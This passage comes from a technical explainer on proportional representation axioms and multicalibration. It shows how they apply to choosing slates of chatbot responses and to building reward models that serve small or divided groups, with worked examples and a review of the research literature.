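Tao and colleagues also question the usual argument that EJR provides a form of stability. The argument is that if a group entitled to ℓ places broke away and chose ℓ candidates itself, a member who already has ℓ approved candidates would gain nothing by leaving. They respond that the rest of the group could easily persuade one satisfied member to go along.

### Checking a finished slate

Someone who didn't help choose a slate may want to verify that it treats groups as promised. JR is easy to check by counting, for each omitted response, the supporters who approve of nothing on the slate and seeing whether they reach the quota. EJR is much harder to check because a violation involves a large group that shares several responses. With 1,000 candidate responses, there are about eight trillion sets of five that such a group might share. There may be shortcuts for particular ballots, but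 the general problem is coNP-complete. This means a violation is easy to confirm once someone points it out, but there is no known fast way to rule out violations in every case.

EJR+ is stronger than EJR but easier to check, since it involves only one omitted response at a time. Brill and Peters go through every omitted response and every ℓ from 1 to *k*, counting the response's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ responses on the slate. For a slate of ten out of 1,000 responses, that takes 9,900 counts. A slate that passes also satisfies EJR, but one that fails may still satisfy it, and checking whether it does remains hard.

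Finding a slate that satisfies EJR is easier than checking whether a given slate does. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) gave the first efficient method, and the greedy justified candidate rule is a simpler one. Both require data on which responses people approve, so a developer has to collect enough ballots or predict the missing ones.

Passing a test of justified representation is more informative in some populations than in others. Xia (2025), in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*, considers people who approve each response independently, all with the same probability. In a large population of this kind, every slate of *k* responses satisfies EJR+ with high probability, so even a random slate would pass. Brill and Peters tested random slates of ten in simulated elections with 100 voters and 50 candidates. Under many settings, these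 slates often satisfied PJR and EJR, but EJR+ was almost always much harder to satisfy, especially when voters' approvals were far from independent. EJR+ is therefore the more informative test where people fall into blocs, though a slate may still pass only because there were few blocs to serve.

### Applying the idea to text

Proportionality can also apply across prompts. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that 60 percent of the people who judge a chatbot's responses dislike emojis and 40 percent enjoy them. If developers combine the judgments separately for each prompt, the majority always wins, so all the training data favors responses without emojis. Peters suggests treating each prompt as a round and favoring people who have won less often so far. Emojis would then win on about 40 percent of prompts. This method requires datasets that link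 each person's judgments across prompts, and Peters warns that the proportionality may disappear when developers fit the reward model or use it to train the chatbot.

Revel and colleagues applied JR itself to comments from Remesh, an online platform where people answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. About 300 people took part in each of two sessions on campus protests and the right to assemble. The team selected eight comments for each of ten questions, so the quota was about 38 people.

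The team scored comments in three ways. "Engagement" counts how many people approve a comment. "Diverse approval" takes the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third score averages ratings from Perspective API, a set of text classifiers, for seven qualities such as curiosity, nuance and respect. For each score, the team compared the eight highest-scoring comments with a selection that had to satisfy JR. The constrained method first adds comments until every cohesive group is represented, then fills the remaining places by score.

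| Score | Questions on which the top eight already satisfied JR | People with no approved comment, top eight | People with no approved comment, JR selection | Best score divided by JR selection's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Diverse approval protects three political groups chosen in advance, but on half the questions it left some other cohesive group unrepresented. Adding the JR constraint improved representation for all three groups on every question, even though the constraint uses no information about politics.

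Requiring JR lowered scores only slightly because opinions fell into few clusters. On every question, one or two comments were enough to represent all the cohesive groups, which left at least six places to fill by score. In theory the loss can be far larger. For diverse approval, the best score can be as much as *k* times the score of the best selection that satisfies JR. The figure of 1.18 for Perspective API overstates the loss due to JR, because the top eight comments already satisfied JR on all ten questions and the loss came from the selection method.

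The team only reranked old comments, so real users might react differently. Participants also voted on only a small share of the comments. A model estimated their agreement with the rest, and the team counted any estimate above 50 percent as approval. Someone whose opinions the model predicts badly may therefore count as represented by a comment they would have rejected.

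## What happens to groups that fall short of agreement

In the population of 100, the slate a1, a2, a3, a4, b satisfies EJR+ but includes no response that members of D approve. D's 30 members form six clusters of five, and each cluster approves a different response. M has 45 members and gets all four responses it approves, although its size entitles it to only two. The slate a1, a2, b, d1, d2 also satisfies EJR+, and it gives ten members of D a response they approve. EJR+ allows either slate, so whether those ten people get a response they approve depends on how the developers fill the two places that no group is entitled to.

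The slate cannot serve the other 20 members of D. Any slate of five that satisfies EJR+ must include at least two responses for M and one for B, which leaves room for only two clusters. Even without that constraint, serving all six clusters would take six places.

Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen representation for groups that are too small or whose members agree only partly. The proposals differ in what a group's members must have in common to qualify for representation, and some set requirements that no slate can meet.

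### Lowering the quota

Becker and Frank multiply the quota by a factor α to lower it as far as each set of ballots allows. For JR, a slate's α is the size of the largest neglected group whose members all approve a common response, divided by the ordinary quota. For EJR, a group of *s* people counts as *s*/ℓ people if they all approve the same ℓ responses but each approves fewer than ℓ responses on the slate.

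In one example, a company with four sites of five people each needs a committee of three. Everyone approves their site's representative. The manager, salesperson and engineer at each site also approve a representative for their role, while the two working students approve nobody else. Common voting rules may elect three site representatives, leaving the five people at the fourth site unrepresented. The committee with the lowest α consists of the three role representatives. It leaves out all eight students, but at most two of them approve the same candidate, so α is 0.3, compared with 0.75 for the three site representatives.

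The number of people with no representative therefore rises from five to eight. Becker and Frank defend their measure by arguing that neglecting large aligned groups may breed resentment. But it depends only on the size of the largest neglected bloc, not on how many scattered people go without. Another of their examples isolates this effect. It has five places to fill and 36 voters arranged in six rows and six columns. Every row has a candidate, as does every column except the last, and the six voters in each of these rows and columns support its candidate. Electing five row candidates leaves out six people, as does electing the five column candidates, but only the six left out by the row committee share a candidate. The row committee therefore has an α of 5/6, and the column committee has an α of 5/36.

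For JR, the measure is neutral towards D. For EJR, it works against D, as three possible slates show.

| Slate | Members of D served | Satisfies EJR+ | α for JR | α for EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, a4, b | 0 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a1, a2, b, d1, d2 | 10 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| a1, b, d1, d2, d3 | 15 | No | 0.25 | 1.125 |

Every slate of five leaves at least one cluster of D with nothing, so α can't fall below 0.25. For EJR, only the slate that gives D nothing at all reaches this minimum. A lower quota strengthens both D's clusters and M. At α = 0.75, M's 45 members are enough to claim three places, and at α = 0.56 they can claim all four of their responses.

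Finding the lowest α also takes a lot of computation. For any fixed α between 0 and 1, deciding whether some slate satisfies the stricter version of JR is NP-complete, as it is for EJR+. Becker and Frank offer an integer program for JR, with one yes-or-no variable for each response and one for each person. It requires the number of unserved supporters of every response to stay below the lowered quota. For 100 people and five places, at most 19 values of α need checking. Fast algorithms for JR also exist when the people can be ordered so that each response's supporters are adjacent, or when the responses can be ordered in a similar way.

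In simulated elections with up to 60 voters, several familiar rules came fairly close on average to the lowest α for EJR, but in some elections their α was more than four times the minimum.

### Agreement on a set of responses

A group might approve no single response in common and still agree on a set of them. *Justified Representation* defines a group *S* as weakly cohesive if it is large enough to pay for a whole set *T* and every member approves at least ℓ of the responses in it:

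$$|S| \ge |T|\,\frac{n}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |A_i \cap T| \ge \ell \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

Full justified representation (FJR) then requires at least one member to approve ℓ responses on the slate. Full proportional justified representation (FPJR) requires only that the slate contain ℓ responses that each have at least one member's approval. Some slate always satisfies both, even with the smaller Droop quota.

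*Likelihood of the Existence of Average Justified Representation* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an election that shows what this adds. Eight voters fill four places, so the quota is two. Voters 1 to 3 approve x1 and y, voters 4 to 6 approve x1 and z, and voters 7 and 8 approve x2, x3 and x4. The committee x1, x2, x3, x4 gives the first six voters one approved candidate each and the last two voters three each. This committee satisfies EJR+, because y and z have only three supporters each and a group needs four voters to claim a second candidate. But the first six voters make up three quotas, and each of them approves two of the three candidates x1, y and z. FJR therefore requires at least one of the six to have two approved candidates on the committee. None of them does, so the committee fails FJR. It also fails FPJR, because x1 is the only elected candidate that any of the six approves.

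D gains nothing from this. Its 30 members are enough to claim only one response, and no response has more than five supporters. D would need 120 members to claim all six of its responses as a set, but the whole population is only 100.

An averaging argument shows that the problem is general. If every member of *S* approves at least one response in *T*, the average response in *T* has at least |*S*|/|*T*| supporters in the group, which the size condition makes at least one quota. Any weakly cohesive group therefore contains a quota of people who all approve the same response. FJR adds no protection beyond JR until ℓ = 2, when it starts to help people like the six voters, who share one favorite and differ on the next.

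### The core

The core drops the requirement that members approve any particular number of responses. A slate *W* is in the core if no group *S* can pay for a set *T* that every member strictly prefers:

$$|S| \ge |T|\,\frac{n}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |A_i \cap T| > |A_i \cap W| \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

The committee in the eight-voter election isn't in the core, because the first six voters are a large enough group to claim x1, y and z, which would give each of them two approved candidates instead of one. Any committee in the core satisfies both FJR and EJR. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, compare the core to fair taxation, in that no group would do better by leaving with its share of the common resources. They also mention a proposal to use such departures to decide when a subgroup should have its own AI system.

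When Berker and colleagues published their paper in December 2025, nobody knew whether every election has a committee in the core. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (2025) had proved that one always exists for up to eight seats. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, September 2026) proved it for any number of seats.

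The proof gives each person a budget of one unit to divide between a reserve and payments for the responses on the slate that they approve. Each person's reserve must be at least as large as any single payment they make. The payments for a response on the slate may total at most a quota, and the supporters of any omitted response must together hold less than a quota in reserve.

Any slate with such a set of payments is in the core. Suppose everyone in a group *S* prefers another set *T*. For each member, let a response in *T* be worth what the member pays for it now if it is already on the slate, and the member's reserve if it is new. Every member gains more responses than they lose, and the reserve is at least as large as any payment, so *T* is worth at least one unit to each member and at least |*S*| units to the group. But each response in *T* is worth at most one quota to the group, and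 each new one is worth less. The group must therefore be smaller than |*T*| quotas, so it can't afford *T*.

Becker and colleagues find a slate with such payments by choosing the slate and the payments together, using a score called harmonic entropy that is higher when each person's budget is spread more evenly. If the supporters of an omitted response held a quota in reserve, swapping that response onto the slate would raise the score, so the highest-scoring slate leaves out no such response. Repeated swaps find a suitable slate in polynomial time. Becker and colleagues also report that two other teams found polynomial-time algorithms for FJR in 2026.

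A computer-checked version of the existence proof covers the usual quota. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the three researchers. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* lists the problem as solved by humans and AI together. Epoch AI reports that Peters doubts the team would have found the proof without the model, and that the model does not appear able to solve the problem from a simple prompt.

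The slate a1, a2, a3, a4, b has payments of the required kind. Each member of M pays 0.2 for each of the four responses and keeps 0.2, and each member of B pays 0.5 for b and keeps 0.5. D's members keep all 30 of their units, or one and a half quotas. But the supporters of any one of D's responses hold only five units, so the slate is in the core. Everyone in a departing group must approve at least one response in *T*, so by the earlier averaging argument, a group can't leave unless a quota of its members approve the same response.

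Becker and Frank describe a three-member core committee that neglects an even larger share of the voters. Eight of the 12 voters approve none of its members. Three of those eight approve the same candidate, but they are one voter short of the quota of four.

### Guarantees for every member

The axioms so far can be satisfied even when only some members of a group benefit. Individual representation, which Becker and Frank also discuss, requires every member of an ℓ-cohesive group to approve at least ℓ responses on the slate. The slate would then have to include d as well as b, which would help the 19 supporters of d who can end up with nothing under EJR+ because 11 other supporters also approve b.

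Overlapping groups can make individual representation impossible, as in the earlier election with 12 voters and three places. Becker and Frank add that even a useful approximation cannot be guaranteed without restricting which ballots people may cast.

Average justified representation, the subject of the paper by Han and colleagues, is a weaker requirement. The members of every ℓ-cohesive group must approve, on average, at least ℓ responses on the slate. Han and colleagues illustrate it with 25 voters arranged in a five-by-five square, who must fill five places. Each voter approves one candidate for their row and one for their column. Any five candidates satisfy EJR. Choosing three row candidates and two column candidates leaves six voters with no candidate they approve, and this fails average justified representation. Choosing all five row candidates or all five column candidates satisfies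 it and gives every voter a candidate they approve.

That requirement can also be impossible to meet. Han and colleagues study large populations in which people approve each candidate independently with the same probability. If the probability is below 1/*k*, cohesive groups almost never form, so the requirement rarely applies. For a range of probabilities above 1/*k*, almost no election has a committee that meets the requirement, though this range narrows as *k* grows. With ten candidates, four places and a one-in-three chance of approval, almost every committee is in the core but none satisfies average justified representation. Real preferences are rarely independent, and experiments that Han and colleagues cite found that even individual representation was achievable under several models once committees were large enough.

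The choice between the two requirements makes no difference to D. None of D's members belongs to a cohesive group, so the slate a1, a2, a3, a4, b satisfies both.

### Equal shares of resources

Under one approach, D has a claim even if its members agree on nothing. Maly, Rey and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Participatory Budgeting via Equality of Resources*, consider cities that let residents vote on which projects to fund. They argue that a city can't measure how much satisfaction a project brings but can measure how much it spends on each resident's wishes. They therefore divide the cost of each funded project equally among its supporters, and a person's share is the sum of these portions. A fair share is the budget divided by the number of people, or the share the person would have if every project they approve were funded, whichever is smaller.

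Each response takes one place on the slate, so five places shared among 100 people give each person 0.05 of a place. Each of D's responses has five supporters and gives each of them 0.2. Every member of D is therefore entitled to the full 0.05, but can get it only if their own cluster's response is on the slate. A member of M gets 1/45, or 0.022, from each of a1 to a4, and so needs three of them. A member of B can get at most 0.04, from b. Giving everyone a fair share would take three places for M, one for B and six for D, or ten in all.

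With only five places, that is impossible. Deciding whether a given election allows fair shares for everyone is NP-complete, and Maly and colleagues propose weaker versions. One requires everybody to be at most one project away from a fair share. D's members meet this condition even though they have no response on the slate, because adding their cluster's response would give them four times their fair share. Even this version cannot always be satisfied.

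Another version, local fair share, is always achievable. It forbids leaving out a project if every supporter would still be below a fair share after it was added. But adding d1 would take all five of its supporters well above 0.05, so developers may leave it out. They may also leave out any response with at most one quota of supporters, because adding it would give each supporter at least 0.05 of a place. The remaining proposals, called justified share, entitle people only to what they can claim as part of a cohesive group, and D contains no such group.

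### Graded agreement

Approval ballots may make group D look more divided than it is. Its members might dislike the majority's responses but find one another's tolerable. They could express that difference if they rated responses instead of only approving or not approving them.

*A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends EJR to voters who assign each candidate a number. A group may name any set of candidates that fits within its proportional share of the places or budget. The group's claim is the sum of the lowest values that any member assigns to each candidate in that set. At least one member must get at least that much total value from the candidates selected. Skowron proves that if the number of voters is divisible by the budget, members of a group with claim *v* get at least (*v* − *u*)/2 on average, where *u* is the highest value anyone assigns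 to a candidate. With approvals, this becomes the familiar (ℓ − 1)/2.

Suppose each member of D gives their own cluster's response a value of 1, the other five clusters' responses 0.3, and everything else 0. All 30 members value d1 at 0.3 or more, and 30 people are enough to claim one place, so at least one of them must get 0.3 or more from the slate. The slate a1, a2, a3, a4, b now fails this requirement because it gives them nothing. Adding any of D's responses gives five members 1 and the other 25 members 0.3.

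D's claim disappears if its members also value a1 at 0.3, because a1 would already satisfy it. So grading helps D only to the extent that its members prefer one another's responses to the majority's. The numbers also need to be comparable across people, so that one person's 0.3 means as much as another's. The existence theorem for the core doesn't carry over, because, as Skowron notes, the core can be empty when people assign numbers instead of approvals.

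Kraiczy and colleagues apply grading to reward functions. For a fixed prompt, let $r_i(o)$ be the reward that person *i* gets from response *o*. A slate *Y* satisfies reward PJR+ if, for every omitted response *c*, every ℓ and every group *S* of at least ℓ*n*/*k* people, at least ℓ responses *o* in *Y* satisfy

$$\max_{i \in S} r_i(o) \;\ge\; \min_{i \in S} r_i(c).$$

If everyone in the group would get at least 0.3 from *c*, the slate must contain ℓ responses that each give at least 0.3 to somebody in the group. Nobody has to decide beforehand what level of reward counts as approval.

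An expanding-approvals algorithm finds such a slate. Everyone starts with a budget of 1, and each place on the slate costs *n*/*k*. The algorithm begins with a high threshold and counts people as approving any response that gives them at least that much reward. Whenever the approvers of an unselected response have at least *n*/*k* left between them, the algorithm adds the response and deducts *n*/*k* from their combined budgets. It then lowers the threshold and continues until the slate is full.

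In the example with ratings, a place costs 20. At a threshold of 1, M buys two responses and B buys b, leaving each with 5. Each cluster of D has only 5, so it can't buy a response. At 0.3, all 30 members of D approve each of D's responses, so together they buy one and have 10 left. At 0, everyone approves everything, and the three groups spend their remaining 20 on a last response, which depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. D is therefore certain of one place. If its members gave one another's responses 0, they would buy nothing at 0.3, and tie-breaking would decide the last two places.

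### When members' tastes lie far apart

Reward PJR+ also has a geometric form. Kraiczy and colleagues represent people and responses as points on a sphere and assume that a person's reward from a response is the cosine of the angle between them. A response in the person's preferred direction gives a reward of 1, and one at a right angle gives 0. A slate satisfies metric PJR+ if, for every group of at least ℓ*n*/*k* people and every omitted response *c*, it contains at least ℓ responses that each lie within a distance *R* of some member of the group. Here *R* is the distance from *c* to the group member farthest from it.

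The guarantee weakens quickly for the other members as the group spreads out. Suppose every member is within an angle β of *c*. Some response on the slate is then within β of one member, but that member may be on the opposite side of *c* from another member, up to 2β away. By the triangle inequality, the second member can be as far as 3β from the response.

| Angle β within which the whole group lies from *c* | Least reward for the best-served member | Least reward for any other member |
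|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0 |

At 30 degrees, every member of the group would get at least 0.87 from *c*, but the slate may give all but one of them 0 or less, where 0 is the value of a response at right angles to their preferences.

### Errors in simulating people

So far we have assumed that the developers know everyone's rewards. In the system that Kraiczy and colleagues study, they have only simulations of people, and querying a thousand simulations for every prompt would take too long. A faster model therefore predicts where each simulation's response would lie on the sphere. The algorithm uses these predictions to select *k* simulations, and the system queries only those.

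Two kinds of error weaken the guarantee. The fidelity gap α, which is unrelated to Becker and Frank's factor, is the largest angle between any person's true preference and the response of that person's simulation. The prediction error η is the largest angle between any simulation's actual response and its predicted position. If a group of at least ℓ*n*/*k* people all lie within β of an omitted response, the slate contains at least ℓ responses that each lie within

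$$\beta + 2\alpha + 4\eta$$

of some member.

The coefficients come from how errors add up during selection. The algorithm uses predicted positions, which can be up to α + η from the true position for a person and up to η for a response. A group whose true distance from *c* is at most β may therefore appear up to β + α + 2η away. The algorithm finds a response that appears at least that close to some member. Converting that apparent distance back to a true distance adds another α + 2η.

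With β at 10 degrees and both errors at 5 degrees, the total is 40 degrees, and the guaranteed reward drops from 0.98 to 0.77. With both errors at 10 degrees, it drops to 0.34. This is a worst-case bound, so typical results may be better. But α and η are maximums over everyone, so one badly simulated person loosens the bound for the whole population. Kraiczy and colleagues leave open how to select simulations when some subgroups are harder to simulate than others. That could matter a great deal to a small minority that the developers have little data on.

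The team tested the method on two sets of simulated people. The first consists of 310 participants in a Remesh session on the 2024 campus protests. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model simulated each participant from a demographic profile, written opinions and votes on other people's opinions. The team generated 1,000 new prompts related to the session's four original questions. The second set comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It has 992 posts and 4,567 users, and the team sampled 300 of the users for evaluation.

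The team compared its algorithm with k-means, a standard clustering method, and with random selection. On both datasets, and for every slate size from three to ten, the algorithm satisfied metric PJR+ on a larger share of prompts than either alternative. Slates selected after querying every simulation always satisfied it. The evaluation treated the simulated responses as people's true preferences, which sets α to zero. It therefore measures the effect of prediction error, but not how well the slates represent the real participants.

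All three methods that select without querying everyone satisfied metric PJR+ less often as *k* grew. Increasing the slate from three places to ten lowers the quota from a third of the population to a tenth. This extends the guarantee to smaller groups, and the team suspects that prediction errors harm these groups more. The scoring may also contribute, since a slate fails if even one group gets less representation than it is entitled to, and more groups are entitled to representation when the quota is low.

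One Remesh prompt asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors even if returns fall slightly. About 80 percent of the simulated responses were in favor. With four places, the quota is 25 percent, so the people who disagreed were too few to be entitled to one. The team's algorithm satisfied metric PJR+ on this prompt. K-means and random selection both failed it because they picked responses from the people who disagreed, which left the large agreeing cluster with too few places.

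Kraiczy and colleagues show how this can happen in an example with six people. Four share one point, and the other two are each alone at different points. K-means selects one response at each of the three points, so everyone gets a response that matches their views exactly. This violates metric PJR+, because the four make up two quotas and are entitled to two responses at their own point, even if the two are identical. Satisfying metric PJR+ means dropping the response at one of the other two points.

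## Multicalibration and the list of groups it protects

Justified representation gives nothing to D, the 30 young rural people in six clusters, because they don't agree on a response. Multicalibration doesn't require agreement, but it covers D only if the developers record the traits that define the group and include D in their list of groups.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Suppose a predictor *f* estimates the probability that a person prefers response *r* to response *s*. Its input *x* contains the prompt, the two responses and the person's recorded traits. The outcome *y* is 1 if the person chooses *r* and 0 otherwise. A Bradley-Terry reward model becomes a predictor of this kind if its scores depend on traits as well as on the prompt and response. Ordinary reward models leave the traits out, so they make the same prediction for everyone who judges a given pair, and that prediction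 can't be right for two groups that choose *r* at different rates.

A group *g* is a set of inputs, such as every judgment by a person under 30, or every judgment by a rural person on a medical prompt. The group family *G* lists all the groups that the guarantee covers, and they may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define two requirements. The weaker one, now called multiaccuracy, is that for every group in *G*

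$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y - f(x) \;\big|\; x \in g\,\big]\Big| \le \alpha,$$

where α is a small tolerance such as 0.02. Multicalibration requires the same at every predicted value *v*:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \;\big|\; x \in g,\ f(x) = v\,\big] - v\,\Big| \le \alpha.$$

The full definition of multicalibration lets the predictor be miscalibrated on up to a fraction α of each group. In practice, developers also sort predictions into bands, such as 0.70 to 0.75, because few judgments receive exactly the same predicted value.

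Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example of a predictor that is multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. Everyone in a group has a 50 percent chance of an outcome, but the predictor gives half of them a probability of 1 and the other half 0. The average prediction is correct at 0.5, but only half of the people with a prediction of 1 have the outcome.

*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a series of requirements between multiaccuracy and full multicalibration that are easier to meet than the latter. The first step up from multiaccuracy also requires *f*(*x*)(*y* − *f*(*x*)) to average about zero in each group. In the example it averages −0.25, so this addition is enough to detect the overconfidence.

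*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) explains multiaccuracy in terms of tests. Suppose someone replaces people's real choices with random choices drawn from the predicted probabilities. If the predictor is multiaccurate, a test that compares totals within any listed group will not detect the substitution, up to the tolerance.

Both requirements average over prompts as well as people. If young people prefer *r* 90 percent of the time on one prompt and 50 percent on another, a model that predicts 70 percent for both can be perfectly calibrated on young people. To rule this out, the list needs groups that combine traits with topics.

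### Fairness gerrymandering

A predictor can treat every group on a short list correctly and still fail the people who belong to two of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but rejects every Black woman and every white man. They call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it, and report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real datasets.

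They require equal rates across a very large collection of subgroups. Multicalibration also uses large collections, but it requires accuracy and lets the rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with a weather forecast that gives one city an 80 percent chance of rain each day and another city 20 percent. If it then rains on eight days out of ten in the first city and two out of ten in the second, the forecast was excellent, even though it gave sunny days in the first city a higher chance of rain than sunny days in the second. Accuracy is clearly the better requirement for preferences, because a model that predicted the same tastes for every group would misrepresent minorities whose tastes differ.

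The gerrymandering problem carries over to predictions of preference. Suppose four groups of equal size judge *r* against *s*:

| | Rural | Urban | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Young** | 80% prefer *r* | 20% prefer *r* | 50% |
| **Older** | 20% prefer *r* | 80% prefer *r* | 50% |
| **Both** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on the whole population and on young, older, rural and urban people as separate groups, but it is wrong by 0.3 in every intersection of age and location, such as young rural people.

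Giving the model access to both traits doesn't necessarily fix this. Gopalan and colleagues note that developers can get multiaccuracy by fitting a weighted sum of group indicators with squared or logistic loss. With one weight for age and one for residence, the best fit here sets both weights to zero, because neither trait predicts anything by itself. A reward model built this way scores *r* and *s* equally for everyone. A correct one would score *r* higher than *s* by ln 4 (about 1.39) for young rural and older urban people, and lower by the same amount for everyone else.

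If the developers add the four intersections to the group family, a prediction of 0.5 violates the guarantee on all of them, and only predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 satisfy it exactly. In a table this small, adding one intersection would be enough. Once the prediction for young rural people is 0.8, the prediction for young urban people must be 0.2 to keep the average for young people at 0.5, and the other two follow in the same way. With more traits, more entries are free, and adding one intersection no longer determines the rest.

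The difference between multiaccuracy and multicalibration matters in the original population of 100, which is less perfectly balanced. Suppose *f* now predicts whether a person approves a1. As before, 26 percent of young people and of rural people do, compared with 64 percent of older people and of urban people. A multiaccurate model that adds one effect for age and one for residence predicts that 13 percent of D's members approve a1, when none of them do. Multicalibration on the same single-trait groups rules this model out. Among young people, only D's members receive the 13 percent prediction, so conditioning on that prediction reveals the error even though D isn't on the list. In the four-way table, everyone receives the same prediction, so conditioning on it doesn't separate anyone from the rest.

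### Groups that a computation can identify

According to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, earlier work on fairness applied calibration to a short list of large and often disjoint groups, defined by traits such as race or gender. The longest possible list would include every subset of people, but a predictor that was right about every subset would have to be right about each person, which is impossible with a small sample.

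Multicalibration protects the groups that a limited class of computations can pick out from the data. The class might cover every group defined by a combination of up to four traits, or every group that a small decision tree can separate. With ten yes-or-no traits, combinations of up to four define 4,520 groups besides the whole population. Developers don't have to guess which of these have unusual preferences, and most of them are groups that no one would think to name. A more powerful class of computations gives a stronger guarantee, which in theory could extend to every group that any efficient procedure could identify.

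Large lists of this kind also exist outside machine learning. Kearns and colleagues cite a 2017 ProPublica investigation of Facebook's hate speech rules, which protected any group definable by a combination of protected traits. Black women therefore counted as a group of their own, which the trial judge in the case against General Motors had refused to allow.

The restriction to identifiable groups also answers the fair objection that someone can always find people about whom a model was wrong once their choices are known. If the model gives *r* a 70 percent chance, its prediction was off by 0.7 for everyone who goes on to choose *s*. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to exactly the people it misclassified. For Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the developers should have caught the error if a computation could have picked out the group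 beforehand. Otherwise, the group may simply have been unlucky.

Multicalibration leaves some minorities out. If the only recorded trait is membership in a community, a predictor can assign everyone in it the community's average and be perfectly calibrated. People with undisclosed debts who each want different financial advice get no protection as a group unless other traits identify them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that multicalibration takes the data as given. If a group's recorded judgments misrepresent what its members want, a multicalibrated predictor reproduces the misrepresentation.

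The protection for very small groups depends on how a paper measures error. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's share of the population by the size of its error. With a limit of 0.01, predictions for a group that is 2 percent of the population could be off by 50 percentage points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error within the group, which is much stricter, but their guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size.

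### Correcting one cell at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor always exists by giving an algorithm that builds one. The algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone. It then looks for a sufficiently large cell (the members of a listed group who share one predicted value) whose average outcome differs from that value by more than the tolerance. It changes the cell's prediction to that average and repeats the search until no such cell remains.

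To see why it must stop, consider a cell that contains a fraction *P* of the population, where the prediction is *v* and the average outcome is *u*. Write Δ for *u* − *v*. For each person in the cell,

$$(y - v)^2 = (y-u)^2 + 2\Delta\,(y-u) + \Delta^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero because *u* is the average of *y*. Moving the prediction from *v* to *u* therefore lowers the average squared error in the cell by Δ². Predictions outside the cell don't change, so the average squared error in the whole population falls by *P*Δ². Squared error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm can make only a limited number of corrections of any given size.

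In the four-way example, each intersection contains a quarter of the population, and the prediction for it is off by 0.3. Each correction, or patch, therefore lowers the squared error by 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225.

| Patch | New prediction | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 for everyone | 0.2500 |
| Young rural | 0.8 | 0.2275 |
| Young urban | 0.2 | 0.2050 |
| Older rural | 0.2 | 0.1825 |
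| Older urban | 0.8 | 0.1600 |

The remaining 0.16 is the disagreement inside each intersection (0.8 × 0.2), which no prediction based on these two traits can remove.

The first patch temporarily makes some predictions worse. Half of young people prefer *r*, which the model had predicted correctly, but after the patch the average prediction for them is 0.65, an error of 0.15. Such errors are unavoidable when groups overlap. The algorithm cannot cycle endlessly between repairing one group and damaging another, however, because each patch lowers the squared error, and returning to an earlier set of predictions would raise it.

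The same argument limits the number of patches. If the algorithm corrects only cells that contain at least 1 percent of the population and are off by at least 0.05, each patch lowers the squared error by at least 0.000025. The squared error starts at 0.25, so the algorithm can make at most 10,000 patches. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a greedy version that always picks the cell with the largest *P*Δ². *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) extends the method to other kinds of error, provided that some quantity falls with every step, as squared error does here.

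The bound depends only on the size of the cells and errors that the developers decide to correct, not on how many groups are on the list. The finished predictor is the original one followed by a series of patches, each of which checks whether a person belongs to a certain group and currently has a certain prediction. The model can therefore be fairly compact even when the list has thousands of groups.

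Developers can also multicalibrate a model they already have. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this can be done with almost no increase in the model's squared error, and that a large change in its predictions means a large improvement. Each patch changes which cells exist, and an algorithm that keeps checking new cells against the same sample may start fitting noise. The researchers therefore borrow methods from differential privacy to limit how much the algorithm's results depend on the particular people sampled.

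### Why the members don't have to agree

A patch uses only the average outcome in a cell. Every group has an average outcome, whether its members are unanimous, evenly split or indifferent, so multicalibration does not require the shared response that defines a cohesive group.

In the original population, a predictor of approvals that is exactly multicalibrated on D assigns D's members an average probability of zero for each of a1 to a4 and b, and of one in six for each of d1 to d6. If all 30 members approved a single response d, their average prediction for d would be 1, and the algorithm would reach it in the same way.

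Each of D's six clusters is certain to approve its own response, but the prediction is one in six for all 30 people. Gopalan and colleagues call it algorithmic stereotyping when every member of a varied group receives a similar prediction. If the developers record occupation and the six clusters turn out to be six occupations, the list can include each occupation, and the predictions for a cluster's response become 1 for its five members and 0 for the other 25 people. If no recorded trait separates the clusters, one in six is the best available prediction. Whether that prediction helps anyone get a response they want depends on how the system uses it.

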